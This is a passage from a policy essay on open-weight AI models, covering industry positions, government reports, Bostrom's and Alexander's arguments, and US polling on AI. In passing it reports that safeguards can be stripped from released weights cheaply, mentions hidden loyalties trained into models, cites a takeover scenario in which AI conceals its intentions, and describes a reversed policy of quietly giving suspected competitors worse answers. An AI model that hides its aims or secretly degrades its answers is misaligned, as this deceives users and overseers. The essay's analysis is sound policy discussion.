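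Electricity is only about 7% of the running cost in this example, so power companies gain little unless grid connections become scarce. The same applies to land. The authorities at Horinger had whole villages demolished to make room for data centres, but a plot without a large power supply is worth little to an AI company. If chips became cheap and abundant, sites with power would run short next.

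A company that owns both models and chips is partly protected from the losses that copying causes. If Claude's weights leaked, Anthropic would lose much of what it earns by selling access. Google would lose some of the value of its stake in Anthropic, but it could rent TPUs to the people running the copies.

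## Stated positions and opinion polls on spreading AI widely

A developer that publishes its model's weights chooses to give up the income it would lose if someone copied them. The debate over whether developers should publish weights began before anyone had built a model worth copying.

### From OpenAI's promise to Bostrom's objection

OpenAI's founders launched it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued at the time that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have superpowers. But in a private email in January 2016, another founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. By 2020 OpenAI was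 selling access to GPT-3 and keeping its weights private.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short run. He worried about the period just before very advanced AI, when shared code and science could bring more developers close to the leader. For example, a leader that is 12 months ahead and needs six months for safety work can do that work and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to three months, doing the work means losing to a rival that skips it. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in any case, but he was much less sure about code and science.

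The blogger Scott Alexander also objected to OpenAI's original plan. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that critics at the time imagined AI as a clever algorithm that anyone could run and improve once it leaked. In fact, people who download a model can use it, but most lack the chips to build a better one. Published weights therefore do less to make the race closer than Bostrom's argument suggests, though followers can still distil the published model into their own for free.

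For years the American government put off deciding whether to restrict the publication of model weights. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, supported letting developers publish weights while officials watched for evidence of danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people uncertain about open models tend to be guided by whichever issue they already care about most.

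### Who wants what

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument, and some American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. An industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged the government to avoid premature restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 companies that had signed by 2 August. Nvidia, Amazon and Meta signed, and Axios reports that Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position on 27 July.

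Nearly everyone involved would gain if their own side won. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out such chips. Many smaller signatories build products on open models. One of them, DoorDash, is among the companies that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated over their use of Chinese models. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, but they lose little by signing as long as they can keep their best weights private.

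Free competitors threaten Anthropic more than they threaten Google, because Anthropic depends on other companies' chips. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to defend its business. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. He does support controls on chips and distillation, which would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

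Andy Konwinski, who published an essay against concentrated power in AI, co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter. He also helped found an institute that funds open research. The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans whose committees become more important when China is a threat. Alexander belongs to the movement that worries about AI taking over, and he wants the movement to save its political influence for that cause. Since people on every side have interests, the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

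### Wide distribution as a check on an elite

The signatories answer the fear of an elite mainly by pointing to competition, arguing that rivalry among companies building on open weights keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". This is right about the models themselves, but when chips are scarce, much of the money goes to the chips' owners, who include several signatories. The signatories more or less admit that open weights aren't enough when they ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

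Supporters' best argument for spreading AI widely is that it makes users less dependent on developers. A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer changes its mind. Foreign users of Claude Fable 5 had no such protection when American export controls cut them off in June.

However, the protection covers only versions people have already downloaded. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones within China. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government could stop the supply of new ones.

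The signatories also say defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to analyse July's attack supports this. But attackers have an advantage even when the models are equal, because a defender has to fix a flaw on every machine that has it, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't been updated. Amodei worries more about biology, where a model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while a defence would take years. He wants tests to settle the question. For now, the signatories' claim is plausible for software, which companies can sometimes repair within hours, but much weaker for biology.

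The letter also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An extreme example would be a secret loyalty in a model used throughout a government, which outside researchers are more likely to find if they can examine the weights. But a popular open model can also be a single point of failure. If thousands of companies build on Kimi K3, they may all inherit the same flaw, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

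These arguments mostly concern whether an elite could keep control. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* disputes the safety argument for giving an elite control in the first place. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he denies that a few companies should therefore decide who may work on the most advanced AI. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly look for mistakes. As an example of what goes wrong, he cites Anthropic's plan to give suspected competitors worse answers without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski's more basic objection is that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

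That is a strong argument about who should decide, but it is less convincing as a theory of safety, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Engineers can study a plane crash and improve the next plane, but an engineered pandemic could do immense harm before anyone learned enough to stop it.

Konwinski's comparison with the early internet is weaker still. Almost anyone could afford to use the internet's open protocols, while he puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Those protocols also didn't stop Google, Amazon and Meta from becoming very powerful. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and access to frontier-scale computing, a more modest remedy than unconditional openness. He admits it couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. It could still be useful if it gave independent researchers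 enough resources to check those laboratories' work.

### What a release gives away

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, which is the main argument for restriction. Anthropic adds that nobody can easily monitor how people use published weights. The House Homeland Security Committee says a user could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that the Z.ai model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

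Even so, Amodei rejects a ban. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He is more worried that an authoritarian government will build better models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to impose severe repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security service.

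If he is right, open weights help authoritarian states mainly when those states couldn't easily have obtained the model otherwise. China's government gains little when a Chinese company publishes a model, because it could probably have obtained the model anyway. It gains more when an American company publishes one, and a smaller dictatorship that can't build its own models gains in either case.

Instead of a ban, Amodei proposes restricting chip sales, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests could come close to a ban in practice. He praises only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro arguably had them by November. Testers should assume that users will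 remove the safeguards, and if they do, an open model could fail where an equally capable closed one passed. Amodei replies that the test results should decide this, and that new training methods may make open models safer.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the industry letter doesn't mention China. The House chairmen's report of 20 November is largely about China. The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. They warn that companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, some of which already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

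The chairmen do support American open-weight models. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also want American open-weight developers to have access to federal computing resources. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

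Replacing Chinese models with American ones would reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden behaviour that those developers had trained into a model. But users could strip the safeguards from an American model just as easily, and the Chinese army could download it too. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company can run a downloaded model without any connection to China, but replacing a model that a company has built into its products can still take months.

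### Waiting for a first serious harm

Alexander expects open-weight AI to be unsustainable in the long run but wouldn't ban it now. He values it as the only kind of AI that can belong to its user, and thinks it could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

Alexander's rule is to put political effort into prevention only if waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking doesn't meet it, because he expects some attacks to cost billions of dollars, after which governments will panic and ban open weights. Similarly, he argues that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly, and that even an attack that killed two people would provoke a ban.

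He acknowledges that attacks are so rare that there may be no warning. Going from twice to 1,000 times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, the whole increase would take three years. With one recognisable attempt every two years on average, the chance of at least one in that time would be

1 − e^(−3 ÷ 2) ≈ 78%

If deadliness doubled every month, the increase would take only nine months and the chance of a warning would drop to 31%.

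A ban would also leave every downloaded copy in use. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models already released when the warning comes can't cause the larger disaster. That condition seems more likely to hold for hacking than for biology. A government acting in a panic would probably also leave advanced AI to the few closed developers it already trusted, and it would have little time to design checks on them.

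### Who Americans think will benefit

Polls can measure what people expect and might support, but the answers depend on the question. In May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 American adult citizens how likely it was that AI would "create economic gains that benefit everyone". 8% answered "very likely", 28% "somewhat likely", 24% "slightly unlikely" and 39% "very unlikely". Adults under 30 were more hopeful, with 45% calling it likely (YouGov, 2026).

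The wording probably makes people seem more pessimistic than they are. Someone who expects nine people in ten to gain could reasonably say it is unlikely that everyone will gain. An undecided person may also find "slightly unlikely" easier to choose than "somewhat likely".

Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports answers that bear more directly on whether an elite would benefit. In June, Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans who were working or loosely attached to the workforce. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) says they were aged 18 to 75 and came from a nationally representative panel. In the survey, 51% thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and about one in seven thought nobody would benefit. Groundwork campaigns for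 progressive economic policies, which could have influenced the wording, but the gap between 51% and 6% is probably too large for wording alone to explain. The question was about AI at work, so people may not have considered what they would gain as customers.

Polls about sharing the wealth from AI need more caution. JUST Capital, a non-profit that rates companies, found that 65% of Americans thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. This is encouraging for supporters of universal basic capital, but people may change their minds when they learn what a policy costs. According to Gizmodo, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies to keep innovating. Only the second option included an "even if" clause, which makes the first easier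 to choose.

### Who Americans want in control

In March 2026, 74% of 1,397 American adults said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Voters were split on who should oversee AI when Fox News asked them in December 2025, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

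That result is hard to reconcile with a poll reported in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), in which seven in ten respondents said Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power. The Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, commissioned the poll. People may trust "the tech industry" to understand AI while distrusting "Big Tech", or the labels alone may affect their answers.

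Americans don't seem eager to give officials unlimited control either. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) covers a survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February, during the government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of AI. Only 29% said companies must give the military full access. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in September, 39% of 2,140 adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

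Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. People may be judging the current administration more than the institutions, so a poll taken under one president is a poor guide to how much power voters would give the next.

None of these questions covered whether developers should publish their weights. Public opinion also can't settle whether an elite could keep its lead, because many people are mistaken about who leads now. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 31% of men and 41% of women in the United States thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 18% of men and 7% of women thought the United States was.

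Many AI experts share the public's worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 71% said the possibility that AI would worsen inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain people deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These answers don't measure how likely the researchers thought either outcome was, and training as an AI researcher gives no special insight into how governments respond to inequality or repression.

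AI experts may also benefit. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.
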